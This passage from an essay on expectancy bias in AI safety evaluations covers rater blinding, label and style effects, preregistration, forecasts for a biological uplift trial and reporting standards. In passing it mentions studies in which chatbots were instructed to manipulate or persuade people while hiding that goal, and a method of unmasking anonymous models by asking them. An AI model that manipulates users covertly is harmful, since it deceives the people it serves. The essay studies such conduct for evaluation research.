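Developers also ask people to rate the safety of a model's answers without having to provoke those answers first. These raters can't coach the model or try harder to get good results from it, so their expectations affect the results mainly through how they judge the answers, which is the grading term (G) in the invented trial's sum. Experiments show that telling people who wrote a text can change how they rate it. Hiding the model's name is easy, but raters may still recognise its style, and there is little evidence on whether this changes their ratings.

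### From a model's answers to a safety score

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new chatbot gives safer answers than its old one. It chooses some prompts, collects answers from both, hides the chatbots' names, shuffles the answers, tells raters what to look for and combines their ratings.

The choice of prompts can favour one model before anyone rates the answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians reviewed over 1,800 answers in difficult mental health conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built its automated tests on these topics around cases its existing models handled poorly.

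Choosing prompts this way can make a new model look better than it is. If two models each fail on a random 30% of prompts, and researchers keep only the prompts and answers on which the old model failed, the old model's failure rate will be 100% and the new model's will still be 30%. Real models tend to fail on the same prompts, so the distortion would be smaller. OpenAI does not explain which model's failures guided the selection, so we don't know whether this distortion affected the clinicians' result. A random sample of prompts avoids the problem, but it may contain very few dangerous conversations.

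Hiding the names stops raters from acting on an opinion of the company or the model. OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model wrote each answer. Some of the 170 clinicians in the wider project wrote ideal answers or advised on the approach, and any who also rated answers would have had reason to expect an improvement. This omission is common. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies and found that 29% reported blinding, 14% did not blind their evaluators and 56% gave no information on blinding.

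Code letters can fail to prevent bias if they never change. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, the letter A stood for the same model on all 40 questions, so a reviewer impressed by A's first few answers could let that impression influence later ratings. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* describes a better method. Researchers reshuffled the codes for every question and kept the key from both the evaluators and the research staff.

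Live chats have another weakness, because a user can ask a model which model it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used this method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, and identified 64 unreleased models from 10 providers. Chatbot Arena discards votes from chats in which a model reveals its identity.

Showing answers in random order protects against a preference for the first answer or the one on the left. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found no sign of such a preference in 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, the French government's equivalent of Chatbot Arena. The model in the first position won 49.94% of the time. Random order doesn't hide differences in speed, though, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that people may find a faster answer more reliable. Researchers can avoid this by generating all the answers beforehand.

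Averaging ratings reduces the raters' individual errors but not the bias from an expectation they share. Suppose each rater's individual error has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a shared expectation leads all of them to favour the new model by 0.3 points. Averaging the ratings of 25 raters cuts the random error to 0.2 points but leaves the bias at 0.3.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a comparison that used several of these steps. The company had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement ask the models for help planning violent attacks. They saw answers from GPT-5's reasoning model and the older o3 side by side, without the models' names, and judged the GPT-5 answer safer 65.1% of the time (95% interval 63.7% to 66.5%).

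The interval is about as narrow as 4,500 independent ratings would give, but all the ratings came from 25 people, who were judging conversations they had steered themselves. OpenAI normalised the ratings by conversation and user, but a different group of 25 people could still give a result well outside that interval.

OpenAI also calls the effect large, citing a Cohen's h of 0.61. Cohen's h measures the gap between two percentages, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 0.61 comes from comparing 65.1% with o3's 34.9%. Comparing 65.1% with the 50% expected if the two models were equally safe gives an h of only 0.31.

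### The same text under different labels

The best way to test a label's effect is to change the label and keep the text the same. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people pairs of passages that told the same short story in a particular style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. One passage was translated from the French writer Raymond Queneau, and the other was by GPT-4. People chose the passage that better matched the style.

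| Labels | How often people chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The difference between correct and swapped labels is 13.7 percentage points (h = 0.28), which is a small effect by convention. Still, correct labels turned a modest preference for GPT-4's writing into no clear preference.

The label for human authorship named Queneau, so the effect may come from respect for a famous author rather than a dislike of AI. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only on AI judges, so the cause of the effect in people is still unknown. Judging how well a text matches a literary style also leaves more room for opinion than many safety judgements do.

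*Attitudes towards AI counseling* is closer to safety, since it concerns support for people in distress. 110 people talked to the same counselling chatbot. Those who believed it was human rated its support at 7.12 on average, and those who knew it was an AI rated it at 6.34, a gap of half a standard deviation. The first group's ratings fell after the researchers told them it was an AI. That fall is weaker evidence, because they had just learned that the researchers had misled them, and being asked the same questions again suggested that their answers ought to change.

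Labels sometimes have only a small effect on ratings. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that students rated exam questions slightly lower for relevance and wording when the label credited ChatGPT, with every average between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7.

Safety raters usually compare two AI models, not an AI and a person. No experiment seems to have given human safety raters identical answers labeled with different models' names. The closest test is *The persuasive power of large language models* (Kunst, 2026), in which 403 American adults debated a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. Participants began with less human-like trust in the "Chinese" chatbot, but it changed their attitudes just as much.

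AI judges can react strongly to model names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the researchers used false labels. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing the true names slightly reduced AI judges' preference for their own answers. Neither result is a good guide to how people react to names, because AI judges reacted about two and a half times as strongly as people did in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

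*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan et al., 2026) compared blinded and unblinded ratings by the same five physicians and found no difference, with a median of 4 out of 5 in both stages. This is only weak evidence that unblinding did not bias the ratings, because the physicians asked different questions in the two stages and talked to the models directly only in the unblinded one. Being able to ask follow-up questions could have raised the unblinded ratings enough to hide a bias against AI.

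### Recognising a model by its style

Hiding a model's name from raters works only if they can't infer it from the text. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) and *InterPol* (2026) both report that software can often identify the model this way. People vary greatly in how well they can do it.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, asked three surgical experts to rate models' answers about mouth cancer. Only some of the models could look up the official treatment guideline. The researchers replaced the models' names with codes and deleted all citations, but the experts still guessed correctly whether an answer was based on the guideline in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses. The score on Bang's blinding index was 0.97, where 1 means that every guess was right, and the researchers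 concluded that the blinding had failed.

In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, three orthodontists guessed whether each answer came from Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The study concludes that the blinding worked. This slightly overstates the result, because all three orthodontists did better than chance and each judged only 30 answers, but most of their guesses were still wrong.

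The surgeons had more clues about which answers were written with the guideline. Those answers averaged 264 words, compared with 484 without it, and were more accurate. As in a drug trial, some correct guesses may therefore have come from the treatment working rather than from a flaw in the blinding.

It is less clear whether recognition changed the surgeons' ratings. Their average accuracy rating for one guideline-based system rose from 3.80 out of 5 in an earlier round to 4.78, which Vollmer and colleagues consider consistent with expectation bias. But the surgeons had apparently become more generous to all the systems. The average for all 13 types of answer in the later round was 4.41, so the five plain models would have averaged about 3.5 even if every answer from a system with extra sources had scored a perfect 5. Four of those five models had averaged 2.7 in the first round.

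Within the later round, access to the guideline raised the surgeons' scores by 0.61 points and an AI judge's by 0.64, although nobody had told the judge which answers used the guideline. This suggests that recognising those answers had little effect on the surgeons' scores, but the judge could have shared the surgeons' preferences, as Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct test would check whether raters who recognise a source also score it differently. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) collects suitable data, because its participants first rate answers by therapists and AI models, then reread them and judge how likely each is to be AI-generated.

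Style can influence raters even when they don't know which model wrote an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues compared votes while holding the model constant, so their results don't depend on a model's reputation. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 52.6%. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%. Adjusting for all the measured style features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

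The adjusted ranking is not necessarily fairer, because bold text may make an answer easier to use. It also matched outside tests of ability no better than the unadjusted ranking did. Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both.

Style and substance can be even harder to separate in a safety rating. OpenAI attributes GPT-5's result partly to differences in how detailed the answers were, and partly to training the model to give a safe partial answer where an older model might refuse. Testers could recognise GPT-5 by either difference. But detail is also part of what they should judge, since vague advice about an attack is usually less dangerous than precise instructions.

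Removing every stylistic difference could therefore remove what the study is meant to measure. For *AI in the Hot Seat*, a comparison of AI models with physicians in cardiac emergencies, a cardiologist edited the AI answers to match the physicians' style and removed disclaimers. This helps conceal the source, but in a safety study an answer may be acceptable only because of its disclaimer. Researchers can instead leave the text intact and ask raters to guess its source after scoring, a check that *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* recommends.

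### What raters are told to look for

Instructions can give raters an expectation even when the models' names are hidden. Suppose a company tells raters, "We have retrained this model to be safer, and we need you to confirm that it works." A rater who is unsure about an answer then has a reason to pass it, or to fail it if the instructions had instead described the model as dangerous.

How much the instruction distorts the results depends on which answers the raters score. If they score a shuffled mixture of old and new answers, the instruction should affect both models' ratings in roughly the same way. If they score only the new model's answers and the company compares those scores with last year's, the whole effect of the instruction looks like a change in safety. The surgeons became more generous over time, which shows how far ratings can drift between rounds, so researchers should always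 have raters score the old answers again.

No experiment seems to have compared how the labels "improved" and "dangerous" affect human safety raters, but other changes to the task do affect ratings of harm. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) prompted 60 raters to draw on their lived experience and left 44 others unprompted. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the prompt and 2.78 without it. The difference was 0.28 among raters with relevant experience and 0.40 among the rest, whereas a prompt that worked only by bringing out such experience should have had more effect on the first group. The prompt may have made everyone more thoughtful, or raters may have taken it as a hint that the researchers expected to find harm.

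Even a carefully worded question can push raters toward one answer. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces the question that 173 American and Indian raters answered about chatbot conversations for DICES, a widely used dataset. It lists violence, bias, misinformation and other problems, then asks whether the chatbot's last reply seems unsafe "for any reason". That wording helps raters notice less obvious harms, but it also encourages them to keep looking until they find one.

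Raters will fill the gaps in vague instructions with their own assumptions, so vagueness is not a solution. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image ratings, found that people judged harm to themselves differently from harm to others, and it was unclear which "others" they had in mind. Good instructions specify what counts as harm, and to whom, without giving an opinion of the model.

*AI in the Hot Seat* went further and hid the study's purpose by telling its 30 evaluators that they were comparing twelve trainee doctors, when seven of the twelve were AI models. This prevents opinions about AI from affecting the scores, but it requires deceiving the evaluators. For most safety ratings, it would be enough to ask people to rate some answers without mentioning that one model is new.

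### Real disagreement about harm

Raters can disagree about harm without any of them being biased. *PluriHarms* (2026) asked people with varied backgrounds to rate how harmful different prompts were. Those who had seen more toxic content online or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. These traits interacted, so gender or politics alone would not be enough to predict a person's ratings. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that demographic groups in the DICES data seemed to follow partly different rules about what is unsafe, but it makes no claim about the cause.

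Researchers can separate disagreement from expectancy bias by randomly assigning labels for an answer's source within each group of raters. Suppose one group rates an answer's harm at 70 out of 100 and another rates it at 40, whether or not they know which model wrote it. That 30-point gap is a disagreement about harm. If both groups add 10 points when told that the answer came from a company they distrust, those 10 points are bias.

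Some variation in ratings comes from individual raters being inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used the PluriHarms data to compare ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts. In 11.6% of 673 comparisons, people either gave scores more than 30 points apart to prompts with the same meaning, or rated the less harmful prompt as worse. These raters may be careless or sensitive to wording, and collecting more ratings would help average out the inconsistencies.

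Collecting more ratings would not settle a real disagreement among raters about whether an answer is safe, and blinding should not remove it. If seven of ten raters consider an answer safe, a majority vote records it as safe and hides the other three ratings, which may come from people who understand a risk that the majority has never faced. A company could also change its safety score just by recruiting different raters. Reporting the spread of ratings and the results for each group of raters shows both the disagreement and how the score depends on who was recruited.

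### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Some safety studies measure whether a model can change people's beliefs, and researchers often hide from participants that the persuader is an AI. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) told participants only at the end that they had not been talking to other people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a design that called both human and AI persuaders "an advisor".

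Participants may realize they are talking to an AI even when researchers don't tell them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy. One group received no disclosure, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that goal. In every group, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those without a label remembered seeing one.

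| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 |

The label made almost no difference, presumably because it told people what they already knew. Disclosing the intent to persuade halved the shift in attitudes. People in that group said they had argued back more, so they may have examined the chatbot's claims more critically. But the disclosure was also a demand characteristic. People who have just read that a chatbot will secretly try to persuade them may not want to admit that it succeeded, and the study relied on self-reported attitudes. A consent form that reveals the persuasive goal could therefore make a manipulative model look less dangerous than it would be in real use, where people get no such warning.

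Other studies also found that a plain AI label has little effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found this for written policy arguments. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flattered its users. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no measurable effect. Warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but did little to reduce its influence on them.

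Labels thus seem to affect people's opinion of a text or chatbot more than how much it persuades them. A safety rating is an opinion of a text, so the null results on persuasion don't justify showing safety raters the model's name.

Persuasion studies also need a suitable control group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people. The control group read information cards, while two other groups talked to a model with a hidden goal. In one of those two groups, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. The card readers knew they weren't talking to anyone, so their results could differ from the other groups' for reasons unrelated to manipulation. The comparison between the two chatbot groups is less prone to this problem, because participants in both had a conversation and could not see the model's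 instructions.

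## Preregistration, forecasts and reporting

Preregistration limits an analyst's freedom to choose the result she expected to find, which blinding the graders doesn't do. In medicine and psychology, positive results are much rarer when researchers commit to a plan in advance, although the main studies can't show that the commitment was the cause. Written forecasts show readers which way the researchers' expectations would have pushed the result. Neither safeguard helps much if the study stays private.

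### How an expectation picks the result

Suppose AI makes no difference in the invented trial, and the statistician tests five independent measures of the plans at the usual 5% level. The chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Half the false positives favour AI, so the chance of at least one significant gain is 1 − 0.975⁵, or 12%. If she expects AI to help, she may report a gain straight away but look for errors in the data when AI users do worse.

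Real measures overlap, which lowers these figures, but each choice about whom to exclude or how to treat missing data raises them by adding possible analyses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study with 12 outcomes and 4 subgroups. If AI had no effect, testing every outcome in every subgroup would produce two or three false positives on average.

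An analyst who expects no uplift can find a supporting result more easily. Suppose AI does help, and each of the five measures independently has a 60% chance of showing it. There is a 92% chance that at least one will fail to show it (1 − 0.6⁵). She can decide that this measure is the most realistic and report no significant uplift. Naming the primary outcome in advance guards against both kinds of selection.

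### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence on registration comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry, before publishing the results.

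The later trials still found benefits, but mostly on outcomes other than the one they had named. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant improvement in some other cardiovascular measure. Counting those as successes would have put the later success rate between 48% and 56%, close to the earlier 57%. The exact rate depends on how many trials found a benefit on both the named outcome and another measure.

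This is suggestive, but registration and date overlap completely in the sample, so no analysis of it can separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, which is evidence against the explanation that later trials faced tougher comparisons. It is harder to rule out that standard care improved, leaving less for a new drug to add.

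Fewer of the later trials had an indirect primary outcome, such as blood pressure or artery width, which may be easier to improve. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, about half of the earlier trials had one, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This change doesn't explain the decline in successes, because among trials that mainly counted deaths, strokes and other clinical events, successes fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

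The timing of registration is a bigger problem. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and the tables give an earlier start date for 18 of the 25 later trials. Researchers may have registered those 18 trials before anyone saw results by arm, but they can't have done so before the trials began. The study is therefore weaker evidence about preregistration than it appears from its headline numbers.

Comparing protocols with published papers gives more direct evidence that researchers switch outcomes. In 2004, An-Wen Chan and colleagues did this for 102 Danish trials and found that 62% had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. Statistically significant results about a treatment's benefits also had more than twice the odds of being fully reported. Researchers probably had good reasons for some of the changes, but if they had only been making honest corrections, significant results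 would not have been favoured.

### Registered reports, and registrations that commit to little

Some journals offer a stricter form of preregistration called a registered report. Before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees to publish the study, so the researchers have less reason to hope for a positive result. Anne Scheel and two colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports.

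*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The registered reports scored at least as high as the ordinary papers on all 19 criteria, and much higher on rigour.

Neither comparison was randomized. Researchers choose whether to use the registered report format, and they may choose it for riskier hypotheses or for repeating findings they doubt. That would lower the success rate without changing how they analyse data. In the quality comparison, only half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal. Reviewers who recognised a registered report and approved of the format could also have marked it generously, which is the same grading bias (G) as in the invented trial.

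Many registrations also commit researchers to very little. A plan to test "whether AI improves the quality of plans" would permit any of the five measures in the example above. A plan that narrows the choice to three measures but leaves open two rules for excluding participants and two ways of treating missing data still allows 12 analyses. Readers may trust the result more because the study was preregistered, even though the analyst could choose among all 12.

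Other researchers register late or not at all. *Registration of published randomized trials* found that researchers had registered 66% of 938 medical trials that began enrolling after 2005. A late registration shows that a trial exists, but it can't show that the researchers chose the outcome before they saw the data.

### What the Active Site team expected

A registration usually records what researchers will measure, but not what they expect to find. Hong and colleagues needed numerical predictions to decide how many people to recruit, so they assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the three core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. They based these figures on a guess for each task and assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would be more likely to succeed at producing a virus.

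| Task | Assumed without AI | Actual without AI | Assumed with AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners' forecast for cell culture without AI was nearly right. Their largest error was on DNA assembly, where they expected AI to help most but the models often gave wrong answers.

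Writing forecasts down also lets people correct their memories of what they expected. In their discussion, Hong and colleagues describe the control arm's success at cell culture as much higher than anticipated, but their planning figure was within three points of the result. They may have meant higher than biologists in general expected. Without the written figure, a reader would probably conclude that the planners had been surprised.

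The Active Site trial's planning figures show which way the researchers' expectations could have biased its result. The null result went against those figures, so expectancy is unlikely to explain it. METR's forecasts allow the same check in its trial of programmers. If the Active Site trial had found 40% against 19%, as forecast, that would have been a reason to examine every unblinded step more closely.

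These numbers came from the people who designed the trial, and the staff who met participants may have expected something else. Researchers could ask each staff member and grader for a private forecast before the first session. They could then check whether participants who dealt with more optimistic staff did better, though a reliable answer would require many staff members.

### Seventy-seven outside forecasts

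Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the trial's last month, so the institute's survey came too late to affect the design. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results.

| Who made the forecast | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
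| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists, who overestimated the success rates most, did worst. But the virologists' median forecasts imply the smallest proportional uplift, which was closest to the result. In percentage points, the superforecasters were slightly closer, with a gap of 8 against 10. The groups were small and chance could explain the differences between them, so this is weak evidence about which kind of expert to ask.

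In the survey, the forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Forecasters also said how a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. Recording this in advance makes a worrying result harder to dismiss.

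After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and the middle half of their answers fell between 6% and 7.5%. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the trial's own 95% interval for the AI arm runs from about 2% to 13%, and because the forecasters had seen one another's answers and some may have moved towards the group. Their estimate now looks low, because Rodriguez and colleagues later found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back in the DNA task.

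### How optimism leaves a trial too small

The planners' optimism also limited what the trial could detect. A common formula for the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with AI. The factor 8.56 applies to a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real).

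| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 115 |
| Actual control rate, doubled by AI | 6.6% | 13.2% | 346 |

Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm. They aimed to enrol 160 in total to allow for dropouts, and recruited 153, which was enough if their assumptions were right. But so few people succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

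With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result, or about 2.6 times the control arm's rate. If AI truly doubled the success rate, the trial could therefore have detected the effect only by overestimating it. Significant results from small trials tend to overestimate effects for this reason.

A null result from a small trial is unlikely to change anyone's mind, because people who expected uplift can say the trial was too small to find it, while those who expected none can take it as confirmation. Researchers can reduce this problem by making the trial large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would change a decision, which is often much smaller than the uplift they expect. To calculate the sample size, they also need a pilot large enough to estimate what share of people succeed without AI.

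### What the reporting standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how AI developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Several concern expectations. Developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. They should explain what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had registered this publicly or with a credible third party. They should also predict how the model's performance will change over the next few months and describe any notable disagreement about the results.

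STREAM's criteria apply to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for a model. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer only provisional advice, based on interviews with people who have run them. They suggest that researchers report how they chose the task and recruited participants, what AI training the participants received, whether the model's safeguards were on, how they dealt with rule-breaking, and which effects the sample was too small to detect. The advice does not mention blinding, but it refers readers to CONSORT, the medical reporting standard, which does. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly flawed study can score full marks if its report is complete.

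*Principles and Guidelines*, which covers randomized trials, is more demanding. It recommends that researchers name one primary outcome, state the direction and size of the effect they expect, publish the full analysis plan, and record every deviation when it happens. If they change the primary outcome or the scoring, they should report the results both ways. Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success but did not report the results under both thresholds.

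On blinding, the guidelines recommend that researchers report, for each role in the study, who knew which arm participants were in, and that they use blind graders who have no other part in the study. They also recommend checking whether graders' scoring drifts over time and setting a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although close agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

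The guidelines' most unusual recommendation is to require a P value below 0.005, rather than 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects, with exceptions for direct replications and very large preregistered studies. The argument for the stricter level is that the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and early mistakes can set bad precedents. With five independent measures, the stricter level reduces the chance of at least one false positive from 23% to 2.5%. The Active Site trial's best results for AI had P values of about 0.02, so they would count as suggestive at most.

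This level is better suited to claims that AI has an effect than to claims that it is safe. A P value of 0.01 for weapons-related uplift would be a serious warning, but a developer could dismiss it because it misses the threshold. The guidelines partly address this with instructions to treat P values as a continuous scale of evidence, and to consider equivalence tests when trying to show that an effect is small. In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The Active Site trial could not have passed such a test with the limit set at a doubling of success on its main outcome, because its interval reached 2.62.

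A low P value does not rule out bias either. When researchers have little idea what effect to expect, the guidelines recommend planning to detect one of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the 0.005 level with 80% power, that requires about 170 to 300 people in each arm. In medical trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated outcomes measured on a scale by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. With 300 people in each arm, a bias of that size would typically produce a P value of about 0.005 even if AI had no effect. A strict threshold therefore makes blind grading more important, because people will have more confidence in any result that passes.

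The authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves studies. Most of the recommendations have long been used in medicine and psychology, but following all 33 is a lot of work for a small team.

Expectations can also influence how researchers word a headline, and no checklist settles that choice. METR explains that it considered presenting its first programmer trial as evidence that developers overestimate AI, rather than as evidence that AI slowed them down. The overestimate was the more robust finding, and many METR researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly. METR still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart, because it trusted the measurement and thought that leaving it out would rely too heavily on its own view of AI. Both options were defensible, and METR published its reasoning so readers can judge the choice.

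### Results that outsiders can't see

A public register also lets people count the studies that are never published. Kaplan and Irvin looked for the main results of 84 heart trials and found that researchers had not published those of 10 trials. Outsiders have no comparable list of uplift trials, so they can't tell how many companies have run one and kept the results private.

Selective publication can make uplift look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose AI truly adds 5 points to a score, and many teams run trials with a standard error of 5 points. If they publish only the significant gains (on a one-sided 5% test), the average published uplift will be about 11 points. If they publish only the non-significant results, it will be about 3. Academic journals have traditionally preferred significant results, while a developer that wants to release a model may prefer non-significant ones.

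McCaslin and colleagues found that system cards and similar reports often omit basic details of the method. In its account of its virology trial with Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, Anthropic does not say who graded the protocols or whether the graders were blind. Some details are too dangerous to publish, and STREAM lets developers give those to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. That would be a reasonable way to handle a sensitive rubric, but developers can safely publish whether the graders were blind.

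Outside evaluators can publish findings that a developer would not, but they often depend on the developer for access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic risk report. METR saw five passages that the public version omitted, and it tried to mark every conclusion that relied on nonpublic evidence. It also published the original review alongside the updated one and explained the differences, so readers could see how its judgement had changed.

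A developer that shares confidential material may want the right to redact an evaluator's report or delay its publication. Redactions can introduce bias even when everyone acts in good faith, because the people who decide what to remove have already seen the results. An employee who believes a model is safe may think an alarming passage would mislead readers who lack the confidential context, and so be more likely to cut it. Evaluators can limit the damage by stating how much the developer removed, why, and whether the missing evidence makes the model look safer or more dangerous.

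Delays can mislead people even if every report eventually comes out. If reassuring reports appear immediately and worrying ones three months later, the public evidence will look too favourable just after a model's release, when many people are deciding whether to use it. Developers and evaluators could prevent this by agreeing, before they know the results, to publish every report after the same delay.

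## Study designs for when participants cannot be blinded

Uplift trials can rarely blind their participants, because people who work with a chatbot for hours know they are using one. Paskov and colleagues discussed this problem in interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such trials. Blinding graders and analysts only partly solves the problem, because participants' expectations still affect their own behaviour. Researchers therefore have to decide whether behaviour driven by expectation is a bias to remove or part of how people really use AI.

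As in the invented trial, whether the extra effort that comes from believing in a model is a bias depends on the purpose of the study. It is a bias if a developer wants to know what the model itself contributes, but not if a government wants to know what would happen after the model's release, because real users will have beliefs about it too.

Even a study of release should exclude some expectancy effects. A control participant may be disappointed at not getting the AI, but a novice outside the trial who was never offered it has no reason to be. Hints in the advertisement and encouragement from staff also occur only in the trial. All but one of the 16 trials covered in the interviews were randomized comparisons of people with and without a language model. That comparison does not answer either question exactly, because it includes both the effect of belief, which a developer would want to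 exclude, and the effect of disappointment, which a government would want to exclude.

Psychiatrists have a similar dispute about psychedelic therapy, where patients can usually tell what they took. *Expectancy in placebo-controlled trials of psychedelics* (Butler, Jelen and Rucker, 2022) accepts that these trials probably overestimate the benefit substantially, but argues that failed blinding should not automatically disqualify a treatment. The alternatives available to AI researchers all have drawbacks too.

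| Design | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model as the control | What the newer model adds to the older one | A larger sample, because the difference is smaller | Uplift that both models provide |
| Concealed model versions | The same, with equal beliefs at the start | A neutral interface for every model | Beliefs that form during use |
| Several levels of access | Whether results improve as models do | Many participants | Precise differences between individual models |
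| Sham AI | Belief alone, or the value of real answers | Building a convincing sham | The effects of trusting real advice |
| Balanced placebo design | Model and belief separately | Deception and very large samples | Whether belief works through optimism or disappointment |
| Measured expectations | What participants expected, and when | A few survey questions | Whether the expectation changed the result |
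| Separate blinded assessors | Performance without most grading bias | Extra graders | Changes in participants' effort |

Blinded assessors add little expense and can be used with any of the other designs. They can't correct for differences in participants' effort, so researchers should record effort too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging active and idle time, questions to the AI, and the number of revisions.

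### A weaker model as the control

If the control group gets an older model, everyone has a chatbot, the same training and similar contact with staff, so fewer people should feel left out. Suppose 8% of people succeed with the internet alone, 14% with the older model and 30% with the newer one. Comparing the two models would show a gain of 16 percentage points, while comparing the newer model with the internet alone would show the full gain of 22.

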